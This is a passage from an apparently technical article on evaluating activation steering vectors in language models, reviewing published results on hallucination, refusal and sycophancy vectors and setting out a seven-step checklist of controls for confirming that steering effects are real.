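Panickssery and colleagues had balanced the answer letters in the same way. Their published vectors for hallucination and refusal kept 94% to 110% of their effect when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B. The refusal vector had no clear effect on free text, so passing the letter test didn't guarantee an effect there. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free text but not on multiple-choice questions. The automatic ratings were more trustworthy here, because the combined scores of three judge models correlated at 0.93 with human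 scores on 180 replies.

### A checklist

The steps below start with tests that need only answer probabilities and end with tests on free text, which takes the most work to judge. They apply equally to cache edits, which still lack even a random-vector control.

1. Reverse the vector at the same strength. An effect in the opposite direction rules out a general disturbance that always pushes the answers one way. The reversed vector needs the same tests of free text as the original, since the hallucination ratings showed a problem only there.

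2. Shuffle the labels by swapping the two sides of half the prompt pairs, and rebuild the vector many times. If the real vector beats the results, the effect depends on which side had which label, and is not something any vector from those prompts would produce. Report the cosines with the real vector, so that readers can tell how different the shuffled vectors really were.

3. Match the disturbance by adjusting random vectors to the same off-target KL. This rules out the possibility that the real vector won only because the model is more sensitive to it than to a random vector of equal length. Use prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and choose the strengths before looking at the behavioural results.

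4. Change the answer format while keeping the vector fixed. New letters, symbols and row orders rule out a preference for an answer label or position. Answers written out in words remove the labels altogether. For sycophancy and truthfulness, add mirrored prompts to rule out general opposition to the user.

5. Test fresh data after fixing the vector, layer and strength. New questions of the same kind rule out a lucky choice of settings. A new topic or task rules out dependence on the wording of the original prompts, which is a stricter test.

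6. Measure general ability, including abilities that played no part in choosing the strength. This rules out large hidden costs only in the areas tested. Mathematics and the prediction of ordinary text are useful additions to multiple-choice knowledge tests, because both deteriorated under steering that had met its limits on such tests.

7. Calibrate the judge of free text against people who don't know which replies were steered. Good agreement rules out an apparent effect that comes from the judge's own errors. The sample should include steered and unsteered replies for every behaviour, because a judge can be accurate on ordinary text and still misread the odd text that strong steering produces.
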